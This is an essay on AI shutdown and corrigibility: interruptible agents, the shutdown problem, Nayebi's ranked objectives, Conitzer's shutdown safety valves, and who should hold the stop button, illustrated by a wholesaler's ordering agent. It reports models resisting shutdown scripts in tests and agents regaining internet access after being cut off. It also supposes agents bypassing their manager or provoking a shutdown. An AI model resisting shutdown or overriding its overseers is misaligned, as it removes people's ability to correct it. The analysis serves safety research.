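Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about agents that learn by trial and error. If the manager often stops the ordering agent on Friday afternoons, and the agent treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to place its orders on Thursdays. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some common learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for instance, judges an action by the best course that could follow it, even if an interruption prevented that course. The guarantee concerns what the agent learns in the long run. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that neither interruptibility nor indifference ensures that an agent is honest or that the agents it creates will accept shutdown.

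### Agents that do not care how long they run

Elliott Thornley's work, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out in detail, helps to explain why indifference is so fragile. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He makes six assumptions about it:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
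- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, but only about the consequences.

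Under these assumptions, an agent that even slightly prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers a good two-hour run to a bad one, but has no preference between any two-hour run and any five-hour run. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option gained a small bonus. An agent without a preference can still lack one after the bonus, just as someone undecided between two careers usually stays undecided if one salary rises by a pound.

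Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind in simple grid games. Each agent collects coins and can step on a square that delays the end of the game. The researchers scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes each possible length of game equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

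In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that such agents can be much less useful than their scores suggest. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. A perfectly neutral agent plays each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, but it still scores 100 per cent for usefulness. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect 100. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

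The loss may be small for the wholesaler's agent, because a separate controller renews its leases and keeps it running. It would matter more for an agent that has to keep itself running, such as a robot that must find its own charging point.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes the human's instruction in every outcome. It requires that blocking a shutdown she has asked for, or causing one she hasn't, is always the worse choice. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another.

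### Ranked objectives

Nayebi also puts some considerations ahead of others, but uses ordinary numbers. He first proves that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment. In the environments he considers, the agent can set its own reward to a very large number, so it gets more reward by doing that than by shutting down.

Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in this order:

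1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The weights have to differ enough that gains on lower-ranked objectives can't make up for a failure to wait. Suppose no order can gain or lose more than 20 points. Weights of 83, 60, 42, 41 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's conditions if one constant in those conditions takes its most favourable value. If the agent then acts without asking, it loses 166 points on the first objective and can gain at most 84 + 41 + 40 = 165 from messages, caution and the task together.

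In a single round, this agent always waits for the human's decision, whatever it knows and however often she errs, so Garber and colleagues' example no longer leads it to bypass her. But it would also wait for the decision of the toddler in the car. Nayebi extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. In these cases, the probability of a violation stays within a limit if training teaches the agent each objective accurately enough. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the conditions, although people can check whether it will do so within a fixed period.

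An agent that always waits may still do harm. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average uses Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) and needs two further conditions. The human must stop every action that she should expect to do more harm than shutdown, and shutdown must not itself be harmful on average. The wholesaler can't assume either condition, because a tired manager misses bad orders and a shutdown with no clerk on duty would leave the care homes without food.

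### An agent that wants to switch itself off

Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes an AI whose main goal is to shut down and whose second goal is to help people if it can't. Designers place the AI inside two nested sandboxes (closed software environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it, and the outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it.

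If the designers are worried that the AI might gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down when anybody visits it, and tell the AI about the page. If the AI gains that access, visiting the page is the quickest way to reach its goal of being shut down. For other dangerous abilities, the designers need to provide other easy ways for the AI to trigger its shutdown.

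Conitzer does not claim that this is certain to work. An AI without an easy route to shutdown may look for a worse one. For example, the wholesaler's agent could order 10,000 cases of juice to make the manager press the button. An AI might also delay its shutdown to finish the second goal, or help similar AIs shut down so that they might do the same for it.

The operator may be a bigger problem. If a useful AI keeps shutting itself down, a company will be tempted to restart it in a stronger inner sandbox, and after enough restarts the AI can no longer reach the shutdown button, so the safeguard fails. Or the AI may work for years before it finds the button, and shut itself down once people depend on it.

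Conitzer suggests adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures as a last resort. He thinks nobody can prove that even this never does harm, unless people agree that they want every AI with worrying abilities to shut down. Otherwise, the goal might shut down an AI that would have turned out well.

### How much resistance to expect

All these designs would be less urgent if agents rarely resisted shutdown. Thorstad examines the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe. People use this claim to answer the objection that we could simply switch a dangerous AI off. He finds that each of the main arguments for the claim needs further premises.

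The argument that survival helps with almost any goal is made about one goal at a time. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. We can conclude that the agent would resist shutdown only if we assume it gives human welfare little or no weight.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem because nobody in it asks the agent to stop. A request can change an agent's preferences, either because the agent cares about the request or because the request is evidence of danger. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. This objection brings back the off-switch game's assumption that the agent treats a request as evidence. Carey's faulty agent doesn't treat requests that way, and a typing error was enough to cause the fault.

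Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that a sufficiently patient agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. If a set favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a set that favours staying on and fits the training just as well. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the sets favour shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

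The experimental evidence is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

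Thorstad points out that carrying on harmed nobody in these tests and that much of the remaining resistance came from one model. OpenAI's agents did cause harm in July 2026, and they regained internet access after responders cut it off. That incident is more worrying than a maths test, though it didn't test whether the agents would obey a clear request to stop.

Training may reduce the problem further. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could give an agent a stable disposition to accept correction.

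Thorstad's main practical concern is the *safety tax*, the performance that designers give up for safety. He thinks they should find out how much resistance to shutdown to expect, and why, before they accept that loss for a remedy like Thornley's. This is reasonable advice about redesigning an agent's preferences. It is a much weaker reason to put less work into the stop path, because an agent can place thousands of wrong orders without resisting shutdown.

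### What a builder can rely on

The wholesaler's engineers can test whether the gateway rejects the agent's orders, but they can't inspect the agent's beliefs to check that its list of possible goals is complete or that it estimates the manager's mistakes correctly.

Carey's game gives an idea of how much this is worth. Suppose the human asks for the safe action and orders any agent that disobeys to shut down, and the hard-coded stop fails with probability q. Nine agents in ten obey and earn 1 point each. If the stop fails on a faulty agent, the human loses 24 points on average, because the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The game is therefore worth:

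0.9 − 2.4q

The game is worth about 0.89 points with the 0.5 per cent failure rate from weekly tests, and about 0.4 with the 21 per cent rate from yearly tests. If the agent can always bypass the stop, q is 1 and the human loses 1.5 points per game. This is another reason to put a deterministic stop in the gateway.

A cooperative agent can still help by finishing or reversing its current order, reporting a broken switch and telling the manager what it knows. But the gateway shouldn't use the agent's confidence to decide whether an order needs approval, because an overconfident agent would skip the approvals that matter most. Instead, the gateway can require approval for every order above a fixed value. If an agent ignores a request to stop and the gateway has to block it, staff should treat that as a sign of a fault like the one Carey describes and keep the agent off until they have found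 the fault.

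## Why the operator's control does not answer to the people affected

Suppose the wholesaler's gateway blocks new orders within five seconds of the manager's command, every drill succeeds, and the agent never tries to avoid being stopped. One night the agent starts sending a small dairy orders for forty times the milk it produces, with a penalty for late delivery. The dairy's owner phones the wholesaler and reaches a recorded message. She has no login to the dashboard, and the gateway would correctly reject a stop command from her because staff have set it up to ignore people with no authority to stop the agent.

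A system may be fully corrigible to its operator while the people it harms cannot correct it. Even if the wholesaler's agent met every condition that Soares and colleagues set, with the operator in place of the programmers, the dairy's owner would be no better off.

The owner's protection depends on what the manager happens to know and care about, and a more reliable switch doesn't change that. This is true even if operators aren't malicious and don't usually ignore complaints.

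### Who pays for a pause

When a product is out of stock, the ordering agent substitutes a similar one. After a software update, an engineer suspects that the agent no longer checks the substitutes for allergens. Pausing the agent while staff investigate would cost the wholesaler £10,000. There is a 2 per cent chance that the fault is real and will make care-home residents ill, doing £2 million worth of harm. The wholesaler would bear 5 per cent of that, mostly through lost contracts. We assume a pause would prevent all the harm.

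| | Wholesaler alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the fault is real | £100,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Expected saving from a pause | £2,000 | £40,000 |
| Cost of the pause | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Net result of pausing | −£8,000 | +£30,000 |

A manager who looks only at the wholesaler's accounts leaves the agent running. Her arithmetic is correct, and the agent would have stopped if she had ordered it to.

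The larger the operator's share of the harm, the smaller the risk that justifies a pause in its own accounts:

| Share of the harm the operator bears | It pauses if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

If the wholesaler bears 5 per cent of the harm, it keeps the agent running at any risk between 0.5 and 10 per cent, even though a pause would be better for everyone combined.

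The same applies when the wholesaler decides how much to spend on the stop path. In the earlier calculation, a second channel was worth an extra £2,000 a year only if a failed stop would cost more than about £470,000. If the wholesaler bears a twentieth of the harm, a failed stop would have to do about £9.4 million of harm before the second channel was worth the money to the wholesaler. People outside the company may therefore end up with a less reliable stop as well as a more reluctant operator.

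The residents could pay the wholesaler £10,000 to pause and still expect to be £28,000 better off, but they don't know about the software update. Even if they did, the expected loss would be £20 for each of the 1,900 residents, which is too little to make it worthwhile for any of them to organise the rest.

### The off-switch game with other people in it

In the off-switch game, the robot counts only what its action is worth to the human at the switch. An agent could instead add up the gains and losses of everyone its action affects. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot roughly like this, which tries to maximise the total payoff of several people who may want very different things.

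The wholesaler's agent is considering a contract that shifts the cost of unsold milk between the wholesaler and a group of small farms. The agent can't tell which side the terms favour and assigns equal probability to each. The manager knows which side they favour, and she decides in the wholesaler's interest.

| The contract favours | Wholesaler | Farms | Everyone | The manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
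| The wholesaler | +5 | −20 | −15 | Permits it |
| The farms | −5 | +20 | +15 | Stops it |

For everyone together, waiting for her decision is worth:

0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 0 = −7.5

Signing without asking is worth 0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 15 = 0, and so is switching off.

| Whose interests the agent counts | Sign without asking | Wait for the manager | Switch itself off | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
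| The wholesaler's | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Everyone's | 0 | −7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |

The manager never makes a mistake by the wholesaler's standard, so an agent that serves only the wholesaler has reason to wait. An agent that also cares about the farms has reason not to wait, because the manager is wrong every time when judged by everyone's interests. Her errors make the covariance in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem negative.

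If the agent that counts everyone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the contract favours the farms, signing is worth 3 and waiting is worth −6, so it signs without asking. At 40 per cent, it switches itself off. At even odds, it is indifferent between signing and switching itself off.

This example contains nothing but conflict, and most of a wholesaler's decisions are not like that. Fresh milk is good for the wholesaler and for the care homes. Suppose that in some decisions the two sides gain or lose together, again by 5 and 20, with gains and losses equally likely. The manager then permits the good contracts and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. If a fraction c of all decisions are conflicts and the agent can't tell which, waiting is worth:

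12.5 × (1 − c) − 7.5 × c = 12.5 − 20c

This is positive as long as conflicts make up less than 62.5 per cent of decisions. An agent that cares about everyone may therefore have good reason to defer to a self-interested operator most of the time.

The manager's own concern for others also matters. If she gives the farms' gains and losses more than a quarter of the weight she gives the wholesaler's, she rejects the contract that favours the wholesaler and approves the one that favours the farms. Waiting is then worth +7.5 to everyone combined. But the agent's designers can't make her care about others.

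### Corrigible to an overseer

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defends one of the broadest versions of corrigibility. He wants AI systems that help him find and correct mistakes in how he built them, keep him informed, and help him make better decisions. He also wants them to help him "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them".

Christiano describes an agent that follows its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the agent itself. When she presses the off button, the agent switches off because she wants it to. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to treat the press as evidence about some deeper goal. Christiano thinks an agent can predict such preferences without a very accurate model of people, since it is easy to guess that someone who presses "off" wants the machine off and doesn't want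 to be misled.

Christiano adds that small errors should shrink over time. An agent that knows the overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that she wants it to understand them better. If it builds a successor, it will try to build one that serves her more accurately. Designers therefore only have to get close enough for this process to begin. By contrast, he argues, if an agent accepts control only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in values could make them adversaries.

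This is an attractive answer to the problem of an agent that nobody can control. It doesn't help the farms, because their interests count only as far as the overseer cares about them. If she wants the contract that favours the wholesaler, an agent of Christiano's kind signs it, and its successors get better at finding similar contracts. The process corrects errors about what the overseer wants, so it doesn't correct a contract she wants, even if that contract shifts costs onto the farms.

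*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows the separation between control and benefit especially clearly, because its method works for nearly any goal. The method first lets the agent refuse a correction without penalty, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent one. It then scores the agent as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent's best plan is then to carry on with the task exactly as before and accept any correction.

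Hudson's definition covers corrections that arrive through "designated channels", which somebody has to designate. In Hudson's set-up, the developer sets the agent's goal, and nothing in the method requires that goal to be a good one. A developer could therefore use the method to build an agent that overcharges pensioners and accepts the developer's corrections.

Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy his conditions for corrigibility and still leave the person giving the orders worse off on average, or benefit her on average without responding to her control. People outside the game have even less protection, since the agent doesn't respond to them at all.

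### Systems that a community can switch off

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI start with the people who are affected by an AI but are not players in the off-switch game. The Living Library's *Civic AI* describes their project as AI that "answers to the people it affects". They propose many small systems, each of which a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off".

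In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk given at Google DeepMind, Tang distinguishes vertical alignment, which is whether an AI loyally serves the person or organisation it works for, from horizontal alignment, which is whether AI systems help people cooperate with one another. Tang points out that perfect loyalty can still lead to conflict, because an action that suits one party may leave others worse off. The paused allergen check and the milk contract are both examples of this.

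Tang and Green hold that the right to correct a system comes from living with its effects. Civic AI argues in its FAQ that affected people should take part even if a machine could make better decisions without them. Their participation may well improve the decisions, but that isn't the main reason for it. In the podcast episode *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), Tang adds that the people who suffer a harm should be the ones to define it.

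A page of the project's website on responsiveness describes how this might work. Civic AI imagines a city bot that handles people's cases after a flood:

1. Speakers of one language report that the bot mistranslates its rules about what counts as proof.
2. Local partners write a translation test, and the project pays them for it.
3. The bot fails the test, which triggers a pause.
4. The city sends doubtful translations to bilingual staff instead of rejecting those cases automatically.
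5. A woman whose case went wrong receives a new decision and an explanation of the change.

The page proposes deadlines of 48 hours for urgent appeals, seven days for standard ones and 30 days for complex ones, with an immediate pause or a switch to a reversible setting in the most severe cases. It calls a right of reply "theatre" if it can't lead to correction, reversal or compensation. By that standard, a complaints address that nobody at the wholesaler has to answer is of very little use to the dairy's owner.

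Tang and Green's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where the government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to discuss how to deal with fake investment adverts. A representative group of 447 citizens then discussed proposals at 44 virtual tables. Tang reports that the final package had more than 85 per cent support across party lines and that amendments passed within months. This is good evidence that affected people can help write rules quickly, but halting a running AI system has a much shorter deadline, and the case doesn't show that a community could meet it.

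Civic AI partly addresses the difference in speed by having citizens decide the conditions for a pause beforehand, so the system can stop without another meeting. These conditions resemble the wholesaler's automatic limits, except that the affected people help choose them.

According to the project's own website, opponents might trigger pauses simply to disrupt a service, so people would have to prove that they have standing without revealing their identity publicly. Tang and Green also leave open who decides where a "local" community ends. If the wholesaler's agent affects farms in four counties and care homes in two cities, it isn't obvious which community should hold the switch, or what happens if the communities disagree.

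One reader of Tang's talk objected that the proposal assumes AI systems that are already mostly aligned, and another that small, limited systems would lose out to ones that seek power without limit. Tang replied that there are two alignment problems and that the project addresses the one between people and groups. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* likewise calls the existing technical methods "indispensable". So these are strong objections to relying on community control alone. A community's order to pause would still have to go through a stop path, where it could fail for all the same reasons as the manager's order.

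### Depending on somebody's goodwill

In the cost-shifting example, the operator has a selfish reason to keep the deployment running. An older argument applies even if the operator always does the right thing. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US party), among them Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere in her life at will, whether or not they ever do. On this view, someone with a kind master is still unfree, though luckier than someone with a cruel one.

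Suppose the wholesaler's manager answers every call from the dairy's owner and pauses the agent whenever she asks. She suffers no loss, but she still has to stay on good terms with the manager, and a less patient successor could end the arrangement without giving a reason. Compensation doesn't remove this dependence, because it only pays her for harm that has already happened.

The operator may be in the same position towards its supplier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) discusses a new Nvidia chip that will let AI agents run on ordinary laptops. The article argues that if the vendor wrote the agent's permissions and can revise them, moving the agent onto the owner's machine changes where the computation happens but leaves the power with the vendor. The wholesaler could own every server its agent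 runs on and still find that an update had changed what the agent may do.

*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) responds to such concerns by proposing a "power right" to take part in setting an AI system's objectives, its data practices and the level of risk it may impose. Existing proposals mostly give individuals a right to an explanation or a chance to contest a decision. Under a power right, the care homes would have a say in how much allergen risk justifies a pause before anybody became ill.

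The argument from arbitrary power supports limiting whoever holds the switch, with rules about when to use it and somebody independent to whom the others can complain. It doesn't support giving every affected person an unrestricted button, because that would create arbitrary power somewhere else. A supplier who could halt the wholesaler's agent at will, for example, could threaten to do so during the Christmas rush unless the wholesaler paid more for milk.

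### Obedience and the concentration of power

People worry that obedient agents will help a few people control everyone else. A government or company that wants to do something abusive usually needs many employees to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If an order needs 20 people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, all 20 will cooperate only about 12 per cent of the time. If obedient agents take over 19 of the jobs, only one person is left who might refuse, and the order goes through 90 per cent of the time.

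Real refusals are seldom independent, and an organisation can often replace the person who refuses, so employees provide less protection than the numbers imply. The direction of the effect is still plausible. Agents that are corrigible in Christiano's broad sense would strengthen it, because they also help the overseer gain resources and keep control of them.

One response is to build agents that obey only legitimate orders. The agent would then have to decide which orders are legitimate, and if it can reject a tyrant's order on its own judgement, it can also reject a necessary repair. But an agent can refuse to do something without refusing to stop, just as an employee can decline to falsify the accounts and still hand over her keys when the company dismisses her.

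In the milk example, an agent that counts everyone's interests can switch itself off rather than carry out a contract that may harm the farms. Switching off is worth 0, compared with −7.5 for deferring completely, and it never requires the agent to override the manager. The agent would refuse some orders to act, but it would still accept any order to stop.

This doesn't recover the benefit of a contract that favours the farms, because the manager can still stop that contract. It also fails when stopping causes the harm. If the wholesaler shuts down the care homes' standing orders to save money, an agent that accepts every stop will allow the shutdown. Somebody other than the wholesaler may have to insist that the deliveries continue.

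### What a single line of command gets right

Three replies defend leaving control with the operator.

One reason is that a single line of command is clear and testable. In a drill with one authorised manager, staff know what should happen after every message. If three parties can each order the agent to stop, order it to continue, or say nothing, there are 27 combinations to specify and test. An agent that accepts instructions from many people is also easier to deceive, as happened with the agent that deleted its files for a stranger.

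An agent that tries to serve several people at once can also be misled, because they may exaggerate. Suppose the wholesaler would gain 5 from a contract and the farms would lose 3. An agent that maximises the total should sign it, but will refuse if the farms claim they would lose 10. Fickinger and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such situations. They explore reducing the problem by having people demonstrate their preferences through real choices, so that they have to give something up to mislead the agent. This may lessen the incentive to mislead, but it would be of little use in an emergency.

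This reply shows that the agent shouldn't be asked to weigh competing commands while it is running, but it doesn't establish that the operator should have the last word. Everyone on an escalator may press the red button, and one press stops it, so the escalator doesn't have to decide whose interests count. A single chain of command can also end with someone who is accountable to others.

A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests how to keep both advantages. In the commenter's example, an AI enforces a treaty between two parties. Neither party could safely have the power to correct the AI, but a court might. The commenter then separates the problem of getting people to make binding commitments from that of getting an AI to follow instructions. If people can bind themselves by any means, an ordinary agent that obeys one of them is enough. In the wholesaler's case, the agent would keep taking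 orders from the manager, and a contract or law would limit which orders she may give. The commenter admits that somebody still has to work out how to construct the court.

The second reply is that an agent which judges whose interests count may resist correction, as in the milk example, where the agent that is 60 per cent sure signs a contract the manager would have stopped. The agent may also be wrong that there is a conflict. Bypassing the manager gains it 7.5 on average if the conflict is real but loses it 12.5 if the two sides' interests coincide, so bypassing her produces a net gain only if more than 62.5 per cent of the conflicts it identifies are real. Carey's mistyped reward shows how a single fault could make an agent confident and wrong, and the switch might be the only way for people to stop it.

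I think this reply is the strongest of the three, at least while nobody can check an agent's judgement reliably. Building concern for others into the agent is fine as long as it leads the agent to object or decline a task, but the means of overruling the operator should belong to people.

### Whether the law already closes the gap

The third reply is that operators already have to obey the law and pay for the harm they cause. In the allergen example, even imperfect courts could make the wholesaler pause, because it would do so if it expected to bear more than 25 per cent of the harm. It already bears 5 per cent, so it would only need to expect to pay about a fifth of what other people lose.

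But several things can prevent even that:

- The residents may not connect their illness with the agent, or may not know who runs it. Hugging Face spent days without knowing whose agents had broken in.
- The operator may not have the money. If the wholesaler's assets are worth £300,000, it can't lose more than that, so a pause saves it at most £6,000 on average. It needs at least £500,000 at stake before pausing makes sense.
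- Money can't undo some harms, including a death.

Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. He drew these from some 1,400 incidents, which he had two language models from different laboratories classify independently under rules he had fixed in advance. Some harms are over before anyone could act, and reported incidents may differ from unreported ones, so it doesn't follow that 80 per cent of harmful systems should have been stopped.

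Perez also examined what was missing in cases where a stop would have been possible. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. The wholesaler needs both, because its agent can do economic harm to a dairy and physical harm to a resident. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and policies Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping, so a general appeal to existing law is weaker than it sounds.

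Liability can also fail when the operator would pay for everything but underestimates the risk. Suppose the wholesaler would bear the full £2 million but thinks there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the allergen check has failed. It expects a pause to save £2,000, so it keeps the agent running. A nurse at one of the care homes has seen two residents react to the same substitute product and would put the chance at 5 per cent, which makes a pause worth £100,000. The wholesaler has the right incentive but lacks the nurse's information, so it will pause in time only if she can reach somebody who has to act on it.

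## Giving affected people a way to stop the system

The wholesaler could put a stop button in the nurse's office. It would then have to decide whether pressing the button stops the agent immediately or only sends a message that somebody must answer. Escalators have the first kind of button, and anyone can press it.

### When anyone may press

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Braddish reported in *Escalator accident* that more than a dozen people walked past him. Perez recounts that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee pressed the stop button at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

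All of those riders were allowed to press the button, and the danger was obvious. In the second accident, that July, the person ahead of the trapped woman did press it, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the woman escaped with a hand injury.

People also press stop buttons when they shouldn't. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the ones on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

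### A stranger with the owner's name

A person has to stand beside an escalator to press its stop button, so nobody can stop a hundred escalators from another country. An agent that accepts stop orders over a network lacks this protection, and a stranger could shut one down by copying its owner's display name. Perez takes this case from Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who found that the agent had relied mainly on the name and tone and had checked nothing else.

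Obeying his orders to delete the agent's files and make him its administrator was probably worse than shutting down, because an owner can restart an agent more easily than recover lost files or take back control of an account. An affected person's stop order should therefore only pause the agent and keep its records.

Perez argues that the agent shouldn't judge whether a valid order binds it. Separate components should check who sent the order, check what that person may stop, and carry it out. The wholesaler's gateway could do all of this. It could give the dairy a code that only pauses orders to the dairy. Someone who stole the code could delay some milk orders but couldn't affect the care homes' food.

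The child in front of the overheating oven has no code, so for physical equipment that an agent controls, Perez wants the law to require a clearly marked manual stop control that anyone present can use without a login or technical knowledge. Like an escalator's stop button, the control is protected from strangers on the internet because they can't physically reach it.

### Dividing the power to stop

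"A right to stop the system" combines several powers, and different people can hold them. The wholesaler might divide them like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request a stop | Anyone the agent affects | A reason to suspect harm, in the person's own words |
| Pause one's own orders | Each supplier and care home | None |
| Pause the whole agent | The manager, or several affected people together | Separate reports of a hazard |
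| Shut the agent down | The manager, a regulator or a court | Signs that a pause is not enough |
| Review a stop | Someone who neither runs the agent nor asked for the stop | The gateway's records and both sides' accounts |
| Restart the agent | The manager, with the reviewer's agreement | A test showing that the fault is gone |

Any employee at a California refinery can recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. The state required employers to allow these recommendations after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Before then, federal law gave employees who saw the danger only a right to refuse work they reasonably believed would cause death or serious injury.

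On current British trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get off safely. Similarly, a care home's request to the wholesaler to stop a new brand of juice could take effect immediately, while a request to stop the standing food orders could go to the clerk on duty.

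People may act on their own if their request gets no response. At Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 Underground passengers left a stopped train by themselves. Nobody had told them that the alarm had reached anyone, and the same had happened at Holland Park ten years earlier. The wholesaler should confirm each request within seconds and say who will decide on it and by when.

The power to pause one's own orders needs the least supervision. If the dairy's owner wrongly pauses the orders for forty times her milk, she mostly delays her own sales, so she has little reason to misuse the power. A pause would have solved her problem on the night she reached a recorded message. It isn't enough when a fault, such as a failed allergen check, affects everyone.

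### A switch with a thousand holders

Suppose 1,000 suppliers, care-home staff and relatives of residents each hold a button that can pause the whole agent. Each presses it wrongly on 0.1 per cent of days, or about once in three years. If their mistakes are independent and one press is enough, the chance of a false stop on any day is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

Requiring several presses on the same day sharply reduces false stops. The last two columns of the table assume a real hazard that each holder has a 2 per cent chance of noticing, so about 20 notice it.

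| Presses needed | Days with a false stop | False stops a year | Hazard stopped if everyone who notices presses | Hazard stopped if one in five does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 231 | Almost always | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 96 | Almost always | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 29 | Almost always | 76% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.3 | Almost always | 37% |
| 10 | Practically none | Practically none | 99.5% | 0.8% |

With a five-press rule, the agent stops by mistake about once a year and stops for nearly every real hazard of this size, as long as the people who notice the hazard press the button. At Davis station, the people who noticed didn't press it. If only one in five presses it, the rule misses most hazards, so a campaign that teaches people to use the button may matter as much as the choice of threshold.

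Waiting for more presses also takes time. If 20 people notice the hazard at random moments over 24 hours and all of them press, the first press comes after a little over an hour on average and the fifth after nearly six. An agent making four writes a second would make about 66,000 writes in between. If the first press slowed the agent down, mistaken presses would slow it on 63 per cent of days. Having the first press page the duty manager, who can stop the agent herself, is less disruptive. She would get about one mistaken page a day and would have to keep reading them, which the staff at Knight Capital did not do with their 97 emails.

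The calculation fails if people tend to make mistakes on the same days. Suppose that on one day in fifty, a false rumour about contaminated rice raises each holder's chance of a wrong press to 1 per cent. On other days people are slightly more careful, so each holder's average error rate is still 0.1 per cent of days. The five-press rule then stops the agent on about 97 per cent of rumour days. False stops rise from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent of all days, or from about one a year to nearly eight.

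Real warnings can fail together too. If the 20 people who notice the hazard all work at one care home and its internet connection is down, none of their presses arrives.

The calculation fails if people collude. Five suppliers who agree to press, or one person with five stolen codes, can stop the agent every day. A threshold of 50 would prevent this, but then 20 people who noticed a hazard could not stop the agent. The wholesaler could instead count one press per organisation and require at least one of the five to come from a care home. A single firm's staff could then not trigger a pause alone, but a determined group of firms still could.

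If stopping the system takes more than one press, a person who is harmed alone can't stop it. Similarly, if a fault affects three farms and five presses are required, those farms can't stop the system by themselves. Small groups therefore need the narrower power to pause their own orders, and a reviewer who has to answer even a single request.

### Who pays for a wrong stop

If each false stop costs £2,000, the one-press rule would cost the wholesaler about £460,000 a year and the five-press rule about £2,700. The wholesaler might want the people who pressed to pay.

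Making holders pay for unnecessary pauses would discourage the people whose warnings are most needed. Suppose five holders have to share the £10,000 cost of an unnecessary allergen pause. The nurse thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault is real, so she expects to lose 0.95 × £2,000 = £1,900 by pressing. By her estimate the pause would prevent £100,000 of harm, but hardly any of that harm would fall on her, so she may well keep quiet.

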